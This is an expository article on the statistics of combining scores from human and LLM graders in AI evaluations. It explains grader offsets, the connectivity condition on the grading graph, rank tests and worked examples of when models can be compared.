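# When scores from different AI graders can be put on a common scale: the connectivity condition

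## Why two graders' scores cannot be compared directly

Developers and auditors evaluate an AI model by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its responses. A task is one question or assignment, and a response is one model's output on one task. If a task has a single correct answer, a program can check the response. Many safety tasks have no single correct answer, so a grader has to read the response and decide how dangerous or how honest it is, usually against a written rubric. A grader can be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that receives the rubric and the response in a prompt and returns a score.

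Graders differ in leniency, so one may give a response a 7 while another, using the same rubric, gives it a 5. A grader's offset is how far its scores lie above or below the panel's reference. It is positive for a lenient grader and negative for a strict one. In educational testing, where much of the theory comes from, the same quantity is called severity and has the opposite sign.

Offsets do little harm to comparisons between models if every grader scores every response. That is too expensive for most evaluations, so a model's score usually depends partly on which graders scored it. An analyst can try to put the graders on a common scale by estimating the offsets from the scores and subtracting them. This works only if responses scored by more than one grader link all the graders, either directly or through other graders.

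### Why panels are incomplete and mixed

The number of items alone can force a panel to divide the grading. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores* describes a certification exam in which 217 candidates each submitted 15 microscope slides of tissue. Eighteen judges had two days to grade the 3,255 slides, so the organisers divided the work so that each slide was graded only once.

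AI evaluations run into the same limit, but a cheap substitute for the human grader is available. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how carefully language models handle causal claims, used an LLM judge for all 480 responses because human scoring would have taken too much time and money. One econometrician then scored 50 of them, all from a single model under a single condition. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts and three candidate judges graded responses to 101 tasks. Two of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and the developers picked o4-mini because it cost less to query.

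Expertise divides panels further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that graders without enough domain knowledge may be unsuitable for technical material. Graders who have that knowledge tend to have it in only one field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tests how much models help people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its panel of 78 had 46 technical experts, eleven or twelve per domain, and 32 operational experts who mostly worked across domains. Each attack plan received four to six gradings.

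It is common for a few experts to score a sample of items and an LLM judge to score all of them. For example, in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored a hundred items that the judge had also scored. The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them about 18 to 24 points higher.

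Human graders have offsets too, and training does not remove them. The slide judges attended a three-hour session and agreed on the criteria beforehand, yet candidates whom the later analysis placed at the same level of competence received from 56 to 64 points out of 75, depending on their judges. Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) examines a German writing exam with 18 trained raters. Two of these raters had 21 essays in common. They gave the same level to five, and the same rater gave the higher level on all the other sixteen, which is too consistent to be random disagreement.

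### The additive model

The simplest way to write this down is

$$s_{gr} = v_r + b_g + \varepsilon_{gr}$$

where $s_{gr}$ is the score that grader $g$ gives to response $r$, $v_r$ is the value of the response, $b_g$ is the grader's offset, and $\varepsilon_{gr}$ is random noise that averages zero. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration with confidence*, use this model for panels that assess research or grant proposals. A response of value 6 will get about 5 from a grader whose offset is −1, sometimes a little more and sometimes a little less.

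Suppose two graders score the same response. Subtract one score from the other and the value drops out:

$$s_{1r} - s_{2r} = (b_1 - b_2) + \text{noise}$$

A handful of such shared responses gives a usable estimate of how much more lenient the first grader is. Now suppose that they score different responses, $r$ and $q$. The difference becomes

$$s_{1r} - s_{2q} = (v_r - v_q) + (b_1 - b_2) + \text{noise}$$

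and there are two unknowns in it. A low score may come from a poor response or from a strict grader, and the number looks the same either way.

The model assumes that one number per grader is enough. A judge that is generous to refusals and harsh on long answers breaks this assumption. Statisticians call this an interaction, and *Skewed Score* (2025), a statistical framework for assessing automated graders, adds a term for it. How often the simpler version suffices is an empirical question. It did reasonably well in *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a reasoning benchmark on which five LLM judges scored every response. When the team calibrated the benchmark separately on each judge's scores, the estimates of model ability correlated at 0.996 on average, so the judges differed mainly by a constant. However, all five judges were language models, so the result cannot be carried over to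 a panel that mixes models with human experts.

### What averaging and equal means do to the scores

For example, an auditor might score two models, A and B, for safety on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is safer. Two human experts, H1 and H2, have time to grade only model A, so the auditor gives model B to two LLM judges, J1 and J2.

| Response | Model | H1 | H2 | J1 | J2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
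| R1 | A | 4 | 3 | | |
| R2 | A | 6 | 5 | | |
| R3 | A | 5 | 4 | | |
| R4 | B | | | 9 | 8 |
| R5 | B | | | 7 | 6 |
| R6 | B | | | 8 | 7 |

Model A's raw mean is 4.5 and model B's is 7.5. How much of the 3-point gap belongs to the models?

Some of the offsets are easy to read off. H1 scores every response one point above H2, and J1 scores every response one point above J2. The gap between the models is harder. Write $\bar v$ for the average value of a model's responses and $\bar b$ for the average offset of the graders who scored them. Then, noise aside,

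$$7.5 - 4.5 = (\bar v_B - \bar v_A) + (\bar b_J - \bar b_H)$$

Reporting the raw means sets the second bracket to zero. This assumes that the LLM judges are exactly as strict as the experts, and attributes the whole 3-point difference to model B being safer. If the judges are actually 3 points more lenient, the two models are equally safe, and if they are 4 points more lenient, model A is safer.

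The error can be large in real panels. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) analysed an exam in which 15 judges rated 287 candidates, with three judges per candidate. One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33. After adjustment for judge severity, the first scored 0.43 and the second 0.41 on the model's log-odds scale, which is a tie given standard errors of around 0.27. A pass mark of 30 points would have failed the first candidate and passed the second.

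Averaging the scores of more graders reduces the error from their offsets only slowly. MacKay and colleagues simulated 3,000 items and 15 assessors on a 100-point scale. With two assessors per item, plain averages missed the true value by about 10 points, and it took more than six assessors per item to reduce the error to 6 points. Estimating and removing the offsets reduced it to the same level with two or three. The simulation favored this method because the data followed the additive model, apart from cut-offs at 0 and 100, and the offsets were spread as widely as the true values.

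Rankings of AI systems can also change. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalyzed OpenAI's human ratings of news summaries, in which 15 raters had scored the output of 19 sources and many summaries had only one rater. The order of the systems changed once the analysis allowed for rater severity. Severity explained only part of the change, because a model without rater terms had already reversed the order of two of the leading systems, but the shift was greater with the raters included.

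The other popular remedy is to give every grader the same mean by subtracting the grader's average from each of its scores. H1's scores of 4, 6 and 5 become −1, 1 and 0, and so do H2's scores. J1's and J2's scores become 1, −1 and 0. Both models now average zero, so the gap between them disappears.

Subtracting each grader's mean score can mistake a difference in the responses for a difference in strictness. The mean includes both the grader's offset and the average value of the responses that grader received, so subtracting it removes both. A grader given the worst batch then looks like a strict grader given an ordinary batch. MacKay and colleagues raise this objection to panels that normalise their assessors' scores, since one assessor's batch may really be better than another's.

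Setting the graders' means equal does no harm when all the graders have scored the same responses. The average value of the responses is then the same for every grader, so subtracting it changes no comparison. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), in which twelve language models grade one another, standardised each judge's scores on the 257 questions with complete scoring, and the ranking did not change. That result does not support standardising scores on a divided panel.

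For models A and B, averaging gives a gap of 3, while assuming equal means gives a gap of 0. Each figure depends on an assumption about the graders that the analyst made before looking at any scores. Patel and colleagues describe the two competing explanations as "my model is stronger" and "my judge is more lenient". We still need to work out how much each explanation accounts for the scores in the table, and whether these twelve scores are enough to determine this.

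### Where the method comes from

Agricultural statisticians faced the problem first. Yates (1936), in *Incomplete Randomized Blocks*, considered experiments with more treatments than there were suitable piglets in a litter. He spread the treatments so that every pair appeared together in the same number of litters, and noted that the differences between litters could then be estimated too. In a grading panel, the graders correspond to litters and the responses to treatments. MacKay, Kenna, Low and Parker (2017) credit the additive model to Fisher (1940), in *An Examination of the Different Possible Solutions of a Problem*. In educational testing, the main source is Linacre's Chicago dissertation, *Many-faceted Rasch measurement* (1989). The many-facet model adds judge severity to the ability of the candidate and the difficulty of the item. It works with the odds of getting one rating rather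 than the next one down, whereas Fisher's model works with points. MacKay and colleagues returned to Fisher's version, remarking that assessment panels seemed rarely to use it. They added weights for how confident each assessor was, and stated the requirement on the panel as a property of a graph.

### Relative standards and absolute ones

Even when a panel's graders share plenty of responses, their scores do not determine the zero point of the scale. Subtracting 2 from every value and adding 2 to every offset leaves the additive model's predicted scores unchanged. For the two experts, values of 4, 6 and 5 with offsets of 0 and −1 reproduce the table perfectly, and so do values of 2, 4 and 3 with offsets of 2 and 1. In both versions, H1 is one point more lenient than H2, and R2 is two points better than R1.

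Analysts fix the zero by convention. MacKay and colleagues, like Patel and colleagues, make the offsets sum to zero, which makes the panel's average the reference. H1 then has an offset of +0.5 and H2 of −0.5. These offsets don't show how far a grader is from the correct score. If every grader on the panel is two points too forgiving of dangerous content, the offsets still sum to zero.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, shows the distinction in real data from twelve LLM judges that scored the same Brazilian exam essays. Sunkavalli measured the judges' severity first against pooled human scores and then against the judges' own centre. The judges ranked in the same order both times, with the strictest and most lenient 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, but the choice of reference changed which judges counted as strict. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that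 did not record who graded which essay, so a claim that a judge is harsher than "the human standard" is only as reliable as those scores.

Agreement among graders does not supply the missing reference. Two equally severe raters will agree closely, but both may be wrong. Eckes calls this the agreement–accuracy paradox. A judge that gives the same scores when it repeats a grading may also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental-hygiene coaching system, cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

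An auditor writing a safety report can test the claim that model B's responses are safer than model A's once the scores are on a common scale, because the comparison depends only on how the graders' standards differ. To test whether model B scores above 7, the threshold for release, the auditor must also decide whose standard defines a 7. The auditor may well choose the experts' standard, and usually should where the subject is technical, but must justify that choice by what the experts know, because no analysis of the scores can show whose standard to use.

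## Deciding what counts as a shared response

The grading graph has a point for each grader and each response, and a line for each score, connecting the grader to the response. Models A and B received twelve scores from two experts and two LLM judges, so their graph has four graders, six responses and twelve lines. The experts (H1 and H2) and model A's three responses form one component, meaning that lines connect them to each other and to nothing else. The judges (J1 and J2) and model B's three responses form another. No path connects an expert to a judge, so no chain of subtractions can compare their standards.

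To draw the graph, an analyst has to decide which scores are for the same response and which come from the same grader. A mistake in either decision can make the graph look more connected than it is.

Two graders share a response only if both scored the same text. Sharing a task is not enough, because a lab that runs the same model twice on one task usually gets two different texts, and one may be more dangerous than the other.

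### Same tasks, different responses

Suppose two developers run the same 100 tasks. The first scores its model A with its own judge J1, and the second scores its model B with J2. It is tempting to treat the tasks as the link between the judges. To see what the tasks contribute, split the value of a response into a part $m$ for the model and a part $t_k$ for task $k$. The two scores on that task are then

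$$s_{Ak1} = m_A + t_k + b_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad s_{Bk2} = m_B + t_k + b_2 + \text{noise}$$

and subtracting them gives

$$s_{Ak1} - s_{Bk2} = (m_A - m_B) + (b_1 - b_2) + \text{noise}$$

Task difficulty cancels out, so neither model can look better by getting easier tasks. But the difference between the models and the difference between the judges appear as the same sum on every task. Averaging over 1,000 tasks instead of 100 would estimate that sum more precisely, but it would not separate the two differences.

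The correct graph for this evaluation has 200 response points, each with one line to a judge, and splits into two components. If the analyst instead draws one point per task, both judges have lines to all 100 points and the graph looks connected.

The developers can fix this by exchanging some transcripts. Say that model A averages 7.5 under J1 and model B averages 6.0 under J2. J1 then scores 20 of model B's responses and gives them 0.9 points more, on average, than J2 did. J2 is therefore 0.9 points stricter, and only 0.6 of the 1.5-point gap belongs to the models. (This assumes that J1 does not favour its own developer's model.)

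Agent leaderboards have a similar problem with scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that even adding infinitely many tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model rankings by only about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from running the models in too few scaffolds. They also point out that a condition's effect cancels out of a comparison only if the models share that condition.

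### Nested grading plans

Statisticians call a grading plan nested when each group of responses has its own graders. Such plans are common because they are easy to organise. Sick (2013), in *Rasch Measurement in Language Education Part 7*, describes a speech contest in which nine teachers judged 51 students. The organisers divided the students among three rooms, each with its own panel of three judges, and gave prizes to the three highest scores overall. When they later analysed the scores with Facets, a program for the many-facet model, the output included a warning about three possible disjoint subsets. Every judge had scored the same three qualities, but no judge had scored speeches in more than one room, so a student could have won a prize because of lenient judges.

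Moving a few judges between rooms would have linked the panels. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for Facets, recommends running the analysis during scoring, while the organisers can still make such changes.

Linking the graders does not always make the models comparable. In an example from Winsteps, two judges share enough performances for a comparison of their severity, but four of the eight people perform only task X and the other four only task Y. The first four get lower ratings, which could mean either that they are less able or that task X is harder. A developer who tests last year's model on the old task suite and this year's model on a revised one has the same problem, however many responses the graders share.

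### Models, tasks and graders together

An analyst who wants to separate models, tasks and graders can fit all three at once, using $m + t + b$ for each score. It seems natural to check the connections two factors at a time, but this is not enough. Three scores are sufficient to show why:

| Score | Model | Task | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | 1 | G1 |
| 8 | A | 2 | G2 |
| 7 | B | 2 | G1 |

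Model A did both tasks and both models did task 2, so models and tasks are connected. Both graders scored model A and G1 scored both models, so models and graders are connected. Both graders scored task 2 and G1 scored both tasks, so tasks and graders are connected too.

There are nevertheless four unknowns: the overall level, the advantage $m$ of model B over model A, the extra points $t$ that task 2 yields compared with task 1, and the extra leniency $b$ of G2 compared with G1. The first score fixes the level. The other two give

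$$t + b = 2, \qquad m + t = 1$$

If the tasks are equally hard, G2 is two points more lenient and model B is one point better. If the graders are equally lenient, task 2 is two points easier and model B is one point worse. Both solutions reproduce the scores exactly.

Now suppose G2 gives model B a score of 9 on task 1. This adds the equation $m + b = 3$, and the only solution is $m = 1$, $t = 0$ and $b = 2$. The analyst has estimated the difference between the graders even though each of the four responses has only one score and the grading graph is still in two pieces.

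The missing link comes from the assumption that model B's advantage over model A is the same on both tasks. If model B's response to task 1 is two points better than the additive formula predicts, the estimate of G2's leniency rises by one point. Estimating the four unknowns uses all four scores, so none remains to check for this error. In the leaderboard data, Hardy and colleagues traced only about 0.3 percent of the variance to particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, but about 24 percent was residual variation, which includes anything peculiar to a single run. Having both graders score the same response avoids this problem because any peculiarity of the text is the same for both.

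Having more scores than unknowns is not enough either. Bérubé (1991), in *Some Properties of Three-Way Layouts*, discusses a design by Shah and Khatri (1973) with sixteen observations. If its rows are graders, its columns are models and its entries are tasks, it looks like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
| Grader 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
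| Grader 3 | Task 8 | Task 6 | Task 1 | Task 3 |
| Grader 4 | Task 7 | Task 5 | Task 2 | Task 4 |

The analyst cannot tell from the scores whether model 1 is better than model 2, even though every grader scores every model, each pair of factors is connected, and there are sixteen scores for fourteen unknowns. If the analyst adds one point to the leniency of graders 2 and 3 and to the quality of models 1 and 4, then takes two points off tasks 3 and 8 and one point off tasks 1, 4, 6 and 7, all sixteen predicted scores stay the same.

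The reliable check is to compute the rank of the design matrix. This matrix has one row per score and one column for each model, task and grader. Each row has a 1 in the columns for that score's model, task and grader, and a 0 elsewhere. The rank is the number of independent equations that the scores supply. With $M$ models, $T$ tasks and $G$ graders, the analyst can estimate every difference between models, between tasks and between graders if the rank is $M + T + G - 2$.

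| Design | Scores | Rank needed | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, 100 tasks, one judge each | 200 | 102 | 101 |
| The same, with J1 also scoring one of B's responses | 201 | 102 | 102 |
| Three-score example | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Three-score example with the fourth score | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sixteen-score design | 16 | 14 | 13 |

However many tasks the two developers add, they have one equation fewer than they need. Each new task adds two scores but only one independent equation, and that equation is needed to solve for the task's difficulty. Exchanging a single response gives them the missing equation, although one response gives a noisy estimate.

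For two factors, checking the graph for separate pieces gives the same answer as computing the rank. Gaure notes in *Multicollinearity, identification, and estimable functions* (2013) that there is no general intuitive theory of this kind for three or more. The best-known partial answer is in Weeks and Williams's *A Note on the Determination of Connectedness in an N-Way Cross Classification* (1964). As Gaure describes their rule, each score is a point, and a line joins two scores that differ in at most one factor. Within each connected group of scores, the analyst can estimate all the differences between models, between tasks and between graders.

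Two scores of one response differ only in the grader, so the rule always links them. But the rule fails some designs that work. In the four-score example, every pair of scores differs in two factors, so the rule finds four separate groups even though the rank is sufficient. Wright's *Introduction to the 'connected' package* applies the rule to the sixteen-score design and finds sixteen groups, and in that case the rank is insufficient too. Passing the rule is enough to show that a design works, so only designs that fail it need the rank computation.

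According to *Find the connected components*, a manual page for the R package lfe, the routine looks at only the first two factors by default. An analyst who enters models, tasks and graders, in that order, gets no check on the graders unless they switch on the Weeks and Williams option.

### Links through the same model or batch

Two graders may have no response in common but have scored different responses from the same model or batch. The gap between their average scores then includes any difference between the responses they received. That difference is zero on average only if the assignment of responses did not depend on how good or difficult they were.

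Many evaluations break that condition on purpose. A team may have an LLM judge screen all the responses and send the alarming ones to an expert. The expert then grades a worse set of responses than the judge does, and so looks stricter than they are. Labeling both sets with the same model's name does not correct for this difference.

Random assignment satisfies the condition. For groups formed at random, Winsteps suggests setting their average abilities equal and treating the remaining difference as a difference in task difficulty. The same step works for graders, but it requires more scores than using shared responses. If response values have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the estimated offset difference is $2(1)/n$ with $n$ shared responses and $2(4+1)/n$ with $n$ different responses per grader. Twenty shared responses therefore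 give the same precision as 100 randomly assigned responses per grader.

Rerunning a model on the same task falls between these cases. Two runs with identical settings differ only by chance, so the first developer could rerun model B instead of asking for its transcripts. Variation between runs would add noise, and any difference in settings would also affect the comparison.

### When a judge becomes a different grader

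The points on the grader side need the same care. An LLM judge becomes a different grader if its developer changes the underlying model version or the evaluation team changes the prompt, rubric or sampling settings. Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and how much the judge reasons before scoring. Any of these changes can raise or lower scores overall. Hardy and colleagues apply a similar rule to the models under test, treating GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and GPT-5 with minimal effort as two models.

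Suppose a judge scores model A's responses in March and model B's in June, and its provider updates it in between. If the analyst records both sets of scores under one name, the graph wrongly shows a single grader linked to every response, and any change in the judge's leniency becomes part of the measured difference between the models. If the analyst records the two versions as separate graders, the graph splits into two unconnected parts, and the June version has to rescore some of the March responses to connect them.

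Starting with too many graders is better than starting with too few, because the analyst can later merge two versions that turn out to have the same offset on shared responses. Repeated runs of one judge with the same settings count as one grader, and the differences between their scores are noise.

### Linkage in the summarisation ratings

In the OpenAI ratings that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed, 15 raters gave 6,312 ratings to 19 sources' summaries of 639 articles. Each rating consisted of scores from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish judged the linkage sufficient because raters had scored several summaries of the same article, which links them through tasks, and because some summaries had more than one rater, which links them through responses. They report no test of whether the graph is connected. Only the 371 summaries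 with more than one rater count as shared responses.

They then fitted a separate model for each of the 19 systems. Within one system each article has only one summary, so articles no longer provide extra links between raters. The only direct links are the summaries that several raters scored, and each system has about 20 of these on average. Connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 summaries if each has two raters, so whether 20 are enough depends on which raters they join.

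T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on summaries from the same news source and then one trained with human feedback. After the scores were adjusted for severity and for how each rater used the scale, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above the summaries written by people.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters had made some systems look strong. Leniency may be part of the explanation, but most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater's constant leniency should largely cancel when systems are compared. The separate fits may also have contributed. Each fit has its own zero, so comparing the 19 averages requires a further assumption, for example that the raters were equally severe on average for every system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

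A single model with the system as a factor might have avoided the separate zeros. They tried one but could not estimate it because of "identification issues", which they do not explain. The likely reason is that each summary belongs to exactly one system. If the model has one term for the summary's quality and another for the system's, adding a point to a system and subtracting a point from all its summaries changes no predicted rating. Winsteps describes the same ambiguity in a model with a term for each student and another for the student's gender. One of its solutions is to leave gender out of the model and average the students' estimates by gender afterwards. For the summaries, this would mean fitting all 19 systems together, with one value per summary and one severity per rater, and then averaging the summary values by system. All 371 shared summaries could then help link the 15 raters.

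## Testing whether the graders are connected

An analyst who knows which grader scored which response can find out whether the graders are comparable without looking at a single score. For the additive model, the rule is:

The scores determine all the values and offsets, up to one constant for the whole panel, if and only if the grading graph is connected.

"Determine" means that only one set of values and offsets fits once the noise has averaged out. The constant is the zero point of the scale.

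### Proof in both directions

Suppose the graph is connected and the scores have no noise, so each score is exactly the response's value plus the grader's offset. The analyst can set any one grader's offset to zero, which makes that grader's scores equal to the values of the responses it scored. If another grader scored one of those responses, its offset is its score minus the response's value. Subtracting that offset from the second grader's other scores gives the values of more responses, which can then be used to find the offsets of more graders. Because a connected graph has a path to every grader and every response, repeating these steps eventually gives all the offsets and values. The only free choice is the first grader's offset, which sets the zero point of the scale.

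For example, suppose that graders 0 and 1 both scored response 1, and graders 1 and 2 both scored response 2. Then

$$b_2 - b_0 = (s_{11} - s_{01}) + (s_{22} - s_{12})$$

where the first subscript is the grader and the second the response. Graders 0 and 2 have no response in common, but grader 1 links them. Bose defined connectedness through chains of this kind in 1947, according to *Connectedness and optimality in multidimensional designs* (1975).

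Now suppose the graph is disconnected, and choose one component. Add $k$ to the value of every response in it and subtract $k$ from the offset of every grader in it. The predicted score for any line inside the component is

$$(v_r + k) + (b_g - k) = v_r + b_g$$

which is the same as before. Predicted scores in the other components do not change either, because their values and offsets are the same, and no score connects one component to another. The fit is therefore equally good for every $k$, but the responses in the chosen component have all moved by $k$ relative to the rest. No analysis of the scores alone can tell which $k$ is right. Collecting more scores inside the components does not help, since the same argument applies to the new scores.

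In the panel for models A and B, the chain that starts at H1 reaches H2 and model A's three responses and then stops.

### The least-squares equations

Real scores contain noise, so different paths between two graders can give slightly different answers. The usual solution is to choose the values and offsets that minimise the sum of squared differences between the actual and predicted scores. MacKay and colleagues derive one equation for each response and one for each grader. If every score has the same weight, these are

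$$n_r v_r + \sum_{g} b_g = V_r, \qquad \sum_{r} v_r + n_g b_g = B_g$$

In the first equation, $n_r$ is the number of graders who scored response $r$, the sum runs over those graders, and $V_r$ is the total of their scores. In the second, $n_g$ is the number of responses that grader $g$ scored, the sum runs over those responses, and $B_g$ is the total of the scores that $g$ gave. For R1 and H1, the equations are

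$$2v_{R1} + b_{H1} + b_{H2} = 7, \qquad v_{R1} + v_{R2} + v_{R3} + 3b_{H1} = 15$$

The six responses and four graders give ten equations for ten unknowns, but only eight of the equations are independent. Adding the equations for R1, R2 and R3 gives the same result as adding the equations for H1 and H2, because both sums count every score in that component once (both totals are 27). One of those five equations is therefore redundant. The same is true of the five equations for the LLM judges and model B, where both totals are 45.

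MacKay and colleagues express this through the null space of the equations, which is the set of changes to the values and offsets that leave every left-hand side the same. Its dimension equals the number of components. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, give a short proof for the same model in experimental design, and it carries over to graders. Suppose that changing the values by $x_r$ and the offsets by $y_g$ leaves every left-hand side the same. Multiplying each equation's change by the corresponding $x_r$ or $y_g$ and adding them all up gives

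$$\sum_{\text{scores}} (x_r + y_g)^2 = 0$$

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so $y_g = -x_r$ whenever grader $g$ scored response $r$. Applying this along the lines of the graph shows that $x_r$ is the same number for all the responses in a component, and $y_g$ is minus that number for all its graders. The only free choice is therefore one constant per component.

On a connected panel, making the offsets sum to zero removes the only free constant. MacKay and colleagues also give a weighted version, which becomes $\sum_g n_g b_g = 0$ when every score has equal confidence. It keeps the average value, counted once per score, equal to the average score. The two rules give the same ranking but can set all the values at different levels. MacKay and colleagues prefer the weighted rule when the actual values matter, as in classifying university degrees. Actual values also matter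 when a model has to score above a release threshold.

Substituting the response equations into the grader equations leaves one equation per grader. In MacKay and colleagues' simulation of 3,000 items and 15 assessors, this reduces 3,015 equations to 15. The corresponding graph has one point per grader and a line between any two graders who scored the same response. If every response has at least one score, this smaller graph is connected exactly when the full grading graph is.

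### Searching the score table

To test a panel, the analyst needs a table with one row per score, giving the grader and the response. Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002), in *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*, describe a suitable search. They wanted to separate the effect of a worker's ability on pay from the effect of the employer, which is possible only if enough workers change employers. In their problem, a worker corresponds to a response and a firm to a grader. For graders, the steps are:

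1. Start a group with any grader who is not yet in one.
2. Add every response that a grader in the group has scored.
3. Add every grader who has scored a response in the group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add. The group is now a complete component.
5. If any graders remain, return to step 1.

The search starts from H1. Step 2 adds R1, R2 and R3, and step 3 adds H2. After that, neither step adds anything, so the search starts again from J1 and finds the judges' component.

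Programmers call this a breadth-first search. An alternative, called union-find, starts with each grader and each response in its own group, then goes through the scores one at a time and merges the two groups that each score joins. It is convenient while grading is still going on, because a new score requires at most one merge. Nobody needs to write either method from scratch, since *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) points to existing functions in the igraph package for R and the Boost Graph Library for MATLAB.

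The analyst should keep the full list of components, including which models' responses are in each, because the number of components can be misleading. Abowd and colleagues found 141,552 components in French payroll data, but the largest contained 974,985 of the 1,166,305 workers, and the second largest had only 31. The panel for models A and B has only two components, but the responses from the two models the auditor wants to compare are in different ones.

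The search should cover the scores that will go into the analysis as well as the grading plan. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that raters who are supposed to change partners between sessions may not do so unless someone supervises them. Pairs that never change partners can split a panel even though everyone rates the same items. LLM judges can also break a plan in ways such as refusing to score a dangerous response or returning text from which the evaluation software cannot extract a score. Either failure disconnects two groups of graders if the unscored response was their only link.

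The search does not depend on the scores, so it is also useful before grading. Winsteps suggests that Facets users fill the planned table with dummy scores and analyse those. This can reveal accidental nesting while it is still easy to fix.

The same search works if the points on one side of the graph are batches. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch, so a search starting from that reviewer reaches all 14 batches in one step. It then reaches the second reviewer through nine batches and the third through one, so the graph is connected. However, as with any link through a batch, Zhang and Esposito have to assume that a recording's difficulty did not affect which reviewer received it.

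### The rank test

The analyst can get the same answer by computing the rank of the design matrix, which for this model has one column for each response and one for each grader. Abowd and colleagues prove that the number of effects the data can determine is the number of workers plus the number of firms, minus the number of components. In grading terms,

$$\text{rank} = R + G - C$$

where $R$ is the number of responses, $G$ the number of graders and $C$ the number of components. A connected panel has a rank of $R + G - 1$.

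| Panel | Scores | Columns | Components | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| The same, with J1 also scoring R3 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Other versions of the test use the graph's Laplacian, a square matrix with the number of lines at each point on its diagonal and minus the number of lines between each pair of points elsewhere. Jochmans and Weidner (2016) note in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* that a rescaled version of this matrix has as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has components. *Branching Fixed Effects* (2025) uses a smaller matrix with one row per firm, which would be one row per grader in a grading panel. If the network is connected, this matrix has rank one less than its number of rows.

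For a model with only responses and graders, the search is usually better than computing ranks or eigenvalues. Those computations need a cutoff below which a number counts as zero, and the cutoff may give the wrong answer if the panel is large and barely connected. The search involves no rounding, and it also shows which graders are disconnected from each other.

### What one added score does to the example

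The gap between models A and B depends on how much more lenient J1 is than H1. Call this difference $d$. H1 gave model A an average of 5 and J1 gave model B an average of 8, so

$$\bar v_B - \bar v_A = 3 - d$$

The original twelve scores fit any value of $d$ equally well.

Now let J1 also score R3, one of model A's responses, and call the new score $x$. H1 gave R3 a 5, so $d = x - 5$, and the gap becomes

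$$\bar v_B - \bar v_A = 3 - (x - 5) = 8 - x$$

The table gives the solution for three possible scores, with the four offsets adding up to zero.

| J1's score for R3 | J1's offset minus H1's | Mean value of A | Mean value of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.5 | B better by 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | A better by 1 |

The auditor can check these results using R3, which both experts consider exactly as good as model A's average response. J1's score for R3 is therefore what J1 would give model A on average, and the auditor can compare it with the 8 that J1 gave model B.

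R3 and J1 are only an example. Filling any one of the twelve empty cells in the table of four graders and six responses would connect the panel, because each cell pairs an expert with a response from model B or a judge with a response from model A.

The rule for setting the zero point changes the values slightly. If J1 gives R3 an 8, requiring the offsets to sum to zero puts both models at 6, while the weighted rule puts both at about 6.15. The models tie under either rule, but with a release threshold of 6.1, the two rules would lead to different decisions.

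Connectedness guarantees a unique answer, but the answer may still be imprecise. The model fits the thirteenth score exactly, whatever it is, so the fit would not reveal that J1 had misread R3. Any error in that score also changes the gap between the models by the same amount. If J1 gives R3 a 9 when it would normally give it an 8, the result changes from a tie to a one-point lead for model A.

### What a disconnected panel still supports

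A disconnected panel still allows comparisons within each component, because adding $k$ to all the values in a component does not change the differences between them. Whatever the judges' standard is, H1 is one point more lenient than H2, R2 is model A's safest response, and R4 is model B's safest. If the auditor had only wanted to compare two versions of model A, both graded by the experts, the missing link to the judges would not have mattered.

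According to Winsteps, disconnection does not affect standard errors or fit statistics in Facets, so a good fit is not evidence of a common scale. The additive model reproduces the original twelve scores exactly, but the gap between the models is still completely undetermined.

Jochmans and Weidner point out that a disconnected graph needs a separate rule for the zero point of each component. For instance, an analyst could make the experts' offsets sum to zero and the judges' offsets sum to zero. That gives a unique solution, in which model B is 3 points better. But this is the difference between the raw means again, and it relies on the same assumption that the two groups are equally lenient. Numbers from separately centred components look as though they are on one scale, so a report that prints them together should label the components.

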